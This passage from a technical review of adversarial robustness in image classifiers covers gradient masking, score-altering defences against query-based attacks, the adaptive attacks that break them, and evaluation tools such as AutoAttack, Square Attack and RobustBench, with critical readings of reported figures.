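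Such a loss is easy to attack as well as possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network before and after extra training on adversarial examples, with a limit of 4 brightness levels:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, FGSM missed many adversarial examples that PGD found. Afterwards, a single FGSM step did nearly as well as twenty PGD steps. The gradient at the image had become a good indicator of how the loss changed throughout the surrounding region, but that region contained fewer adversarial examples.

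The gradients also become smaller without vanishing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues examined ImageNet networks and found that the average l1 norm of the gradient fell from 3,892 to 37 for one Swin Transformer. Gradients in robust networks are largest along the edges of objects, rather than in flat areas as in ordinary networks. A network trained only to align its gradients with image edges, with no penalty on their size, reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

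A classifier can have smaller input gradients and yet a more irregular loss surface. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, with classifiers trained on labels. The reinforcement-learning classifiers had smaller input gradients, but the gradient's direction changed much more from one PGD step to the next. Adversarial training makes the direction change less. Both findings explain why PGD has more trouble with the reinforcement-learning classifiers, but neither shows that their adversarial examples lie further from the original inputs.

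### Masking learned from single-step attacks

The effect of adversarial training depends on the attack used in it. FGSM is much quicker than PGD, but it tests only one point, at a corner of the allowed region. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples equally well by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that the gradient at the image points to a harmless corner while adversarial examples remain elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2016, when a network trained on small FGSM changes resisted direct attacks much better than transferred ones.

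The switch can happen suddenly during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM examples with random starting points. Until about the 43rd pass through the data, it was nearly as robust under ten steps of PGD as the network with the gradient penalty. Its robustness then collapsed, and at the 57th pass it classified 52% of FGSM images correctly but only 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and someone who tested only with FGSM would not have noticed it.

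The gradient penalty uses the same straight-line estimate of the loss as FGSM, but the network trained with it did not collapse. A likely reason is that the penalty depends directly on the size of the gradient. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by curving the loss function so that the FGSM step ends at a harmless point, but this doesn't shrink the gradient at the image.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with one or two steps of PGD had 0.0% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, although two steps were enough when training with the linearity penalty. In the network adversarially trained with two steps, the loss was much further from linear than in one trained with twenty, and the perturbations PGD found for the two-step network looked like random noise.

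## Changing the returned scores to mislead query attacks

The owner of a remote classifier can change the scores it returns without changing the network. An attacker without the weights has to use those scores to work out how to change an image, and may run out of queries if the scores are misleading. As long as the predicted labels stay the same, the decision boundary hasn't moved and every adversarial example still exists, so these defences only try to make them harder to find.

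### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let f(x) be the output margin that the attacker computes from the returned scores. To estimate its gradient, the attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a small distance μ along it, and measures how much the margin changes:

g = [ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ · u

This is a finite-difference estimate. Take the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, 4), input (1, 1) and a margin of 7, and let μ be 0.01:

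| Direction u | New margin | Change divided by μ | Estimate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.07 | 7 | (7, 7) |
| (1, −1) | 6.99 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

After three queries, the two estimates average to (3, 4), the exact gradient. If the attacker then lowers both input values by 0.05, the margin falls to 6.65. Images have thousands of values and deep networks aren't linear, so estimates for real image classifiers are rougher. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran NES, an attack of this kind, with 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet.

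Other attacks make random changes to the image instead of estimating the gradient, and keep a change if it lowers the margin. Square Attack, for example, changes square patches. With an l∞ limit of 0.05, it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, using 115 queries on average.

### Rounding and hiding the scores

Both kinds of attack rely on small differences between scores, so the simplest defence is to return fewer digits. Suppose the service in the example rounds the margin to one decimal place. With μ = 0.001, both new margins are returned as 7.0 and the estimate is zero. With μ = 0.1, they are 7.7 and 6.9, so rounding doesn't change them and the estimate is exact again. Rounding still hinders the attacker somewhat, because a longer step is less accurate on a real network. Rounded probabilities are a bigger obstacle when the network is confident. With two classes and two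 decimal places, the more likely class's probability is returned as 1.00 whenever the logit gap is above about 5.3.

A service can also return only the label, but the Boundary Attack needs nothing more. Brendel and colleagues used it against two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, and wrote in 2017 that deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, argued instead that users need confidence scores to know when a prediction may be wrong. For this reason, some defences keep the scores but distort them.

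### Random Noise Defense

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to the image in every query. The attacker now measures

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are two separate draws. In the linear example with ν = 0.02, the noise gives this difference a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the true differences are only 0.07 and −0.01.

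The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, which is Expectation over Transformation applied to scores. A hundred repeats reduce the error from 0.14 to 0.014. A step ten times as long also improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, without extra queries, at least for a linear classifier. Qin and colleagues' analysis also finds that how well the defence works depends mainly on the ratio ν/μ.

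When Qin and colleagues set both the noise and NES's step to 0.01, the attack almost always succeeded, and they concluded that earlier work had overestimated small noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) had reported that a little noise neutralises most query attacks. Larger noise lowers accuracy on ordinary images. At ν = 0.02, accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

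They also tested averaging at ν = 0.02, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Query budget per image | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 times the number of repeats | 23.8% | 29.5% | 30.9% |

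Averaging helped Square Attack even within a fixed query budget. It hurt NES on ImageNet, where taking fewer steps outweighed the benefit of cleaner estimates. However, NES used a step size of only 0.001 in this test, a twentieth of the size of the noise. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of repeats, and NES succeeded on 75.5% of ImageNet images and 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

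Qin and colleagues argued that averaging has a limited effect because their bound on the attacker's remaining error stays above zero no matter how many times the attacker repeats a query. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, objected that this is an upper bound, while a defender needs a lower one. An upper bound allows the error to be large but doesn't guarantee that it is.

The noise helped more when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 49.9% of Square Attacks failed against adversarial training alone, and 73.0% failed with the noise added.

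### Reversing the trend

Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, edits the logits after the network has computed them. Chen and colleagues divide the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverse the trend inside each one. If l is the true margin and a is the midpoint of its interval, the linear version reports

l′ = a − (l − a)

When the true margin l is between 0 and 6, the midpoint is 3, so the reported margin is 6 − l. An image with a true margin of 5 gets a reported margin of 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, the reported margin rises to 2, and the attacker discards a useful change. A change that raises the true margin to 5.5 lowers the reported margin to 0.5, so it looks like progress. The reported margin stays positive, so the predicted class doesn't change.

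The defence then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to bring the margin close to its target and the top probability close to a calibrated value, one that matches how often such predictions are correct. The adjustment adds about 0.15 milliseconds per image, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the average calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46%.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy after 100 and 2,500 queries per image. These are their results for Square Attack, with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

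| Defence | CIFAR-10, 100 queries | CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries | ImageNet, 100 queries | ImageNet, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.38% | 0.09% | 52.27% | 9.25% |
| Random noise | 60.83% | 49.15% | 58.67% | 50.54% |
| Adversarial training | 78.30% | 67.44% | 59.20% | 51.11% |
| AAA, linear version | 81.36% | 80.59% | 63.13% | 62.51% |

AAA scored higher than adversarial training without moving the decision boundary. But an attacker who knows the linear rule can simply search in the opposite direction, and this lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 81.36% to 57.31% within 100 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which reports

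l′ = l − 0.7τ · sin( 2π(l − a)/τ )

As the true margin falls through an interval, the reported margin falls, rises and falls again, so an attacker cannot lower the true margin throughout the interval by only lowering or only raising the reported one. In the same 100-query test, searching in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%.

### Attackers who know the rule

In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both published an attack that alternates between lowering and raising the reported margin. It starts by lowering the margin and switches direction after a set number of tries without progress. Dashtbani and colleagues named it the Pendulum attack. Against the sine version on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images alone and on 81.42% with the alternation, after an average of 2,946 queries. A test that stopped at 100 queries therefore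 had little chance of revealing the weakness.

Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries on ImageNet. On the RegNet-Y network, alternating directions reduced the sine version's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% and the linear version's from 79.9% to 17.5%.

An attacker who knows the linear rule exactly can do even better by applying it again to the reported margin, which recovers the true margin apart from the small calibration adjustment. For example, a reported margin of 1 gives back the true margin of 5. The sine version is harder to undo because true margins of about 0.6, 3 and 5.4 all produce a reported margin of 3.

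Fu and colleagues proposed a replacement that cuts each interval into 50 narrow bands and alternates between two formulas. In the lowest interval, a true margin l is reported as 1.8 + 0.7l in one band and 1.8 − 0.3l in the next, so 4.9 becomes 5.23 and 5.0 becomes 0.3. Alternating directions no longer helped the attacker. The most successful of the four tactics they tried, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a trap, left a WideResNet with 60.9% accuracy. But the same tactic left the undefended network with 58.1%, while plain Square Attack left it with 1.6%. The tactic is weak even without the defence, so the 60.9% is poor evidence that the defence works.

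An attacker who knows the two formulas can also undo this rule and recover the true margin from a single answer, because a reported margin above 1.8 must come from the first formula and one below 1.8 from the second. None of the four tactics used this method.

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed Random Logit Scaling, a defence that multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for each query. This preserves the logits' order but changes the gaps between them. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the method but not m, and who may send up to 10,000 queries per image. With m between 0.5 and 10, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%. Against a defence that adds input noise of 0.01, averaging raised the rate from 56.8% to 82.7%.

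Averaging isn't the only way to deal with a random scale, however. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits, the ratio

(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

doesn't depend on m. For logits of 6, 2 and 1 it is always 0.8, and it reaches zero when the second class catches up with the first. The attacker in their threat model sees the scaled logits and could follow this ratio without any repeats, but their adaptive tests used only averaging.

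The newest test is in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026). The paper's defence uses the network's derivatives to choose probabilities whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise, 43.4% with the sine version of AAA and 30.7% with the new defence.

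On ImageNet, the Pendulum attack raised the success rate against AAA from 26.7% to 40.5%. Against the new defence, plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, the Pendulum version on 30.1% and the averaging version on 24.0%. Javeri and colleagues took the Pendulum and averaging results as evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attackers, but neither tactic targets this defence. The Pendulum attack exploits the rise and fall of AAA's reported margin, and averaging doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. These results don't show how well an attack designed for this defence would do.

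### Labels and substitute models

A defence that preserves every label has no effect on an attack that uses only labels, as both Chen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues acknowledged. Chen and colleagues thought such attacks too inefficient to matter much, and compared one with Square Attack, which uses scores, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With an l2 limit of 0.5, 2,500 queries of the label-only attack left accuracy unchanged at 94.78%, while Square Attack reduced it to 18.75%. With a limit of 2.5, the label-only attack reduced accuracy to 10.38%. Attackers without scores therefore need to change the image more or make many more queries.

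Transfer attacks also avoid the altered scores, because the attacker computes gradients on a substitute model. Qin and colleagues left these attacks out, arguing that attackers rarely have the target's training data. But Papernot and colleagues had already trained substitutes without that data in 2016, mostly on synthetic images that they generated during training and sent to the target for labels.

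Chen and colleagues came close to measuring this when they tested QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the target's answers. QueryNet reduced the accuracy of the linear version of AAA to 50.01% after 100 queries and 49.63% after 2,500, while Square Attack had left it at about 80%. Since the later queries lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points, the substitutes probably caused most of the loss in accuracy.

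### The argument from query cost

Defenders reply that real attackers can't send unlimited queries. Chen and colleagues pointed out that an outsider doesn't know which defence a service uses and needs queries and effort to find out. Dashtbani and colleagues conceded that enough repeated queries can remove their defence's randomness, but argued that repeating them makes the attack more expensive and easier to detect.

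In their Pendulum results, successful attacks on the sine version took 2,946 queries on average. If we include failed attacks and assume each used its full budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker needs about 5,200 queries per adversarial example, compared with 115 for the undefended network. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, the cost per example rises from about 12 cents to about 5 dollars. That could deter only attackers who need a large number of adversarial examples, such as a million.

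An attacker sends many nearly identical images, so a service that stores past queries can detect the attack and block the sender. Qin and colleagues noted that attackers can respond by leaving long intervals between queries, so the service has to store and search a long history.

Increasing the number of queries an attack needs therefore protects a classifier only under a narrow threat model. The attacker must have no access to the weights and no good substitute model. The service must charge for queries or limit them, and must be able to link queries from the same attacker. The limit must also be too low for label-only attacks or attacks designed around the particular defence to succeed. If the owner publishes the weights, an attacker can remove the step that alters the scores and follow the network's own gradients.

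## Tests that tell masking from robustness, 2018 to 2026

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't show whether the images that survived an attack have no adversarial examples within the limit or the attack failed to find them. Since 2018, researchers have described symptoms of a failed search and built attacks that fail less often. These symptoms and attacks can expose a network that isn't robust, but they can't prove robustness.

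### Five warning signs

After breaking most of the ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that point to masked gradients. Each would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack were finding the adversarial examples that exist.

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, and it corrects its direction along the way. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
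- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do. If the extra knowledge makes the attack weaker, the gradients are misleading it.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Random changes do much less harm than chosen ones, so a gradient attack that loses to 100,000 random draws isn't following a useful gradient.
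- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed, and many more are available.

The third sign is easy to check on images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l∞ limit of 0.5 can turn every image a uniform mid-grey. The classifier then gives them all the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10% on ten equally common classes.

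One paper nevertheless reported nearly 40% accuracy at this limit for a defence that combines several networks using error-correcting codes. It argued that the steep fall in accuracy as the limit grew was evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence did mask its gradients, and traced the problem to its implementation, which passed the scores through a numerically unstable series of sigmoids, logarithms and a softmax. They removed the unstable steps, targeted each wrong class in turn from five random starting points, and cut accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

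### A defence that passed all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to use it as a checklist and treated a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Their example was Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They then repeated the attack with Expectation over Transformation, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws at each step. These are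 the results for one version of the defence with a limit of 4/255:

| Training | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.12% | 50.94% | 50.94% (no noise to average) |
| Adversarial training with noise in the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise lowered robust accuracy by more than six points, although it had seemed to raise it by almost ten. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, noise and limit, and every one did worse against attacks that used averaged gradients than the same network without noise.

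The checklist probably missed this because the noise degrades the gradient without destroying it. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so PGD still beats FGSM and succeeds more often when the perturbation limit is larger, but it finds fewer adversarial examples than it could. Popovic and colleagues relied on the defence's original paper for the finding that none of the five signs appeared. They did not repeat all five checks on their own networks, although their figures show PGD beating FGSM. They recommended adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warned that even this would not catch every case.

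### AutoAttack's step-size rule

Many evaluations fail simply because they run PGD with poor settings. To remove this source of error, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

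Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. A fixed step causes trouble because large steps explore the allowed region but overshoot, while small ones climb well but only near the start. Auto-PGD begins with a step of twice the limit, enough to cross the whole region, and works as follows:

1. Take steps as in PGD, but combine three quarters of each new move with a quarter of the previous one, so that the attack tends to keep its direction.
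2. At fixed checkpoints, count how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, closer together towards the end.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of those steps raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the attack did not halve the step there.
4. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

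Auto-PGD spends more steps exploring before it settles when it is given a longer run. With the cross-entropy loss, it did better than the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which ordinary PGD did best with a fixed step of twice the perturbation limit. Croce and Hein likened PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

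### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

A better step size can't help if the gradient is zero. One of the two Auto-PGD attacks maximises the cross-entropy loss, which has this problem when the logits are large. For the other, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

DLR = − ( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and turns positive once another class wins. Multiplying all the logits by the same number multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 2 and 1:

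| Loss | Logits 6, 2, 1 | Logits 600, 200, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.025 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0 |
| Difference of logits (Carlini and Wagner) | 2 − 6 = −4 | 200 − 600 = −400 |
| DLR | −4/5 = −0.8 | −400/500 = −0.8 |

Because the scaling factor cancels for every input, scaling the logits doesn't change the gradient of DLR with respect to the input either. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on DLR, and neither operation changes the classifier's predictions. The ratio would also cancel the random multiplier in Random Logit Scaling.

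For one CIFAR-10 network from 2019, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack's loss function. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the DLR loss. Dividing the network's logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective, because it restored the cross-entropy gradient.

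AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, one after another. For a target class t, the loss is

− ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator averages two logits because, if the target were the third-highest class, the original denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did.

### FAB and Square Attack

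The third attack, FAB, comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It looks for the smallest change, in l1, l2 or l∞ distance, that alters the prediction, rather than maximising a loss within a limit. Like DeepFool, it steps towards a flat approximation of the boundary. It follows the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. Its images lie on or very near the boundary, where a slightly different random draw can restore the correct label, so FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences.

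The fourth attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, which needs only the model's scores. For an l∞ limit of ε, it goes like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, shift the whole square up or down by ε from the original image.
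3. Query the model, and keep the new square if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score has shrunk.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 29 pixels a side to 4. Squares suit image networks because the first layer usually applies small square filters across the picture, and a solid square completely covers more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, attacks with squares needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 for attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels.

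Square Attack unexpectedly revealed gradient masking in an adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network against l∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with l2 changes of length 2.5. One run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy and 100 runs left 36.0%, but a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Adversarial training gives useful gradients for the kind of change used in training but may mask them for another kind.

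Square Attack also exposed logit squeezing with much less computation. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues had needed 10,000 restarts of PGD to reduce a squeezed network's accuracy to 5.0%, while one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, Square Attack reduced accuracy only to 7.2%, compared with 1.7% for PGD with 100 restarts.

### How far the published figures fell

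Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. They tested nine randomised defences separately, averaging the gradients over random draws for three of them. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

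Several of the networks used smoothing defences described in earlier sections. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with perturbations limited to 8/255, and includes adversarial training for comparison.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity penalty | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
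| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE), larger network | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss alone | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

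The local linearity penalty was the only case where AutoAttack didn't lower the reported figure. Its designers had used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack lowered the figures for CURE and PGD adversarial training by about three points each. For all three defenses, the gradient-based attacks give results within about three points of each other. Square Attack leaves accuracy seven to nine points higher than the full set does, as expected, because it has less information about the model.

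In the Max-Mahalanobis rows, the network trained with this loss alone kept 89.48% accuracy under the white-box cross-entropy attack. That was over 50 points more than under a black-box attack, which is the second warning sign. With adversarial training added, accuracy under attack had seemed to be 55.0% but turned out to be 43.48%, slightly lower than with plain adversarial training. The two networks had different designs, so this doesn't prove that the loss did harm, but the apparent gain disappeared.

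Auto-PGD with plain cross-entropy loss cut the Jacobian-regularised model's accuracy to 2.06%, so its gradients were good enough to guide an attack, and the original attack had been too weak.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued in the same year that no automatic tool can be enough. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of each. Almost none of the defences studied in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet the evaluations were still wrong. Designers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking whether it suited their own.

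Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a defense's paper and code. The attacker guesses why the original attacks failed, tests that guess with the simplest attack that could work, and adds complexity only if that attack fails. Every break in their study used already well-known techniques.

One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In every layer of the network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the logits jump. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, and the gradient describes only the small plateau around the current point. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. AutoAttack had only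 partly succeeded against another network with this defence, leaving 18.50% accuracy. Most of its success came from Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

An evaluation can also fail when the gradients are fine. One defence trains a detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is too low. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct detector gives 5 and the highest-scoring wrong one gives 2, a change that raises both by 3 increases this loss but leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even its maximum need not be a successful attack. They instead chose a wrong class and maximised the difference between its detector's score and the highest score among the other detectors. Repeating this for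 every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues summed up the case against fixed tests in an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to AutoAttack too, which was tested on four of the 13 defences they studied. On two of these it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. But designing an attack by hand takes skill and time, and two teams may get different results. Tramèr and colleagues partly addressed this objection by publishing their code and contacting the designers of all 13 defences. Twelve teams replied and accepted the results.

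### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can be exact and of normal size and still point an attack in the wrong direction. Most attacks on the output margin try to lower the correct logit and raise a rival logit. If one logit has a much larger gradient near the image, it mostly determines the attack's direction, even if changing the other would reduce the margin more.

Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 0.03 in either of two opposite directions, called left and right, and the output margin is 0.5. Moving right lowers the correct logit by 100 per unit of distance and moving left raises it at the same rate, but the correct logit stops changing after 0.01 in either direction. The rival logit falls by 60 per unit to the right and rises by 60 per unit to the left, over the full 0.03.

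| Position | Change in the correct logit | Change in the rival logit | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to the right | −1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 to the left | +1 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 to the left | +1 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

An attack that follows the gradient of the margin moves right and stops at a margin of 0.1. The adversarial example is to the left, past a region where the margin rises. An attack that follows only the gradient of the rival logit moves left from the start and finds it.

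Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, treats imbalanced gradients as a form of masking distinct from obfuscated gradients. The Margin Decomposition attack targets this problem by attacking the parts of the margin separately before attacking the whole. According to Talluri, it was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### Signs of failure within an attack run

The record of a run can also reveal that an attack has failed, often before anyone needs a second attack for comparison. Tramèr and colleagues give several examples:

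- The loss is still rising at the last step. One defence, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other, had faced only ten steps of PGD. A version of the attack that started at the original image did better than one with random starts, another hint that neither had finished. Its designers had reported 30.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 0.00%.
- The loss jumps up and down. Against k-Winners-Take-All, PGD found its few adversarial examples by chance while the average loss hardly moved in the right direction.
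- Two similar losses give very different results. Against one detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the logit gap. The code turned out to leave out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that can be 10⁻⁵ or less on a confident prediction and near 1 on an uncertain one.
- The attack succeeds on the way but ends in failure. PGD can cross the boundary and come back, so code that checks only the final image misses some adversarial examples.

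*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studied whether the path of a PGD attack also indicates how robust a network is. It recorded all 20 steps of the attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks had trained on adversarial examples, one with a limit of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their average loss curves were almost the same, ending 0.052 apart, yet under attacks with a limit of 0.2, one network kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

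That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Durgule recorded the curves with a limit of 0.1. The two networks kept 72.98% and 75.26% at that limit, so similar curves are to be expected. The same problem weakens Durgule's finding that the step at which each prediction first fails clearly separates the networks.

Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more useful. They compare the gradients at successive attack steps using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with the less steady gradients was at least as robust at both limits, so an unsteady gradient doesn't by itself prove masking. The study included no defence that masks its gradients, so it doesn't show how the gradient direction would change during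 an attack on one.

### RobustBench and automatic screening

RobustBench, a ranking of defended models, made AutoAttack the common test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the ranking already covered more than 120 models. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy, so it can include stronger evidence from other attacks. The 2022 paper also replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from similar attacks.

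In 2026, Talluri took ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench to test AUTO-ART, a program that screens a network for masking before running any computationally heavy attacks. The program raises an alarm if at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds: the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of known cases of masking. However, Talluri chose the first signal's threshold to reach that rate on 12 known cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the program detects new ones.

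The first signal is also unsuited to detecting masking in many smoothing defences. It flags large gradients, but a network with inflated logits has a loss gradient close to zero and would pass. On its own, the signal also flagged an adversarially trained network from 2020 that Croce and Hein had tested. In their tests, Auto-PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 45.90% with cross-entropy loss and 43.22% with DLR loss, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it only to 53.32%. Gradient-based attacks are normally the stronger ones when gradients aren't masked, so the flag was probably a false alarm.

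AUTO-ART also estimates robustness without any attack, by comparing the distance between classes in the network's internal features with the spread inside each class. This takes about a thirtieth of the time, and it ordered the ten models much as AutoAttack did (a Kendall's tau of 0.82). But all ten are established models from the ranking. A network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss would probably score very high, because the loss trains it to form tight clusters around distant centres, yet AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one such network to 0.00%. A fast screen like this may help decide which models to examine first, but it can't replace attacks when a defence shapes the features the screen measures.

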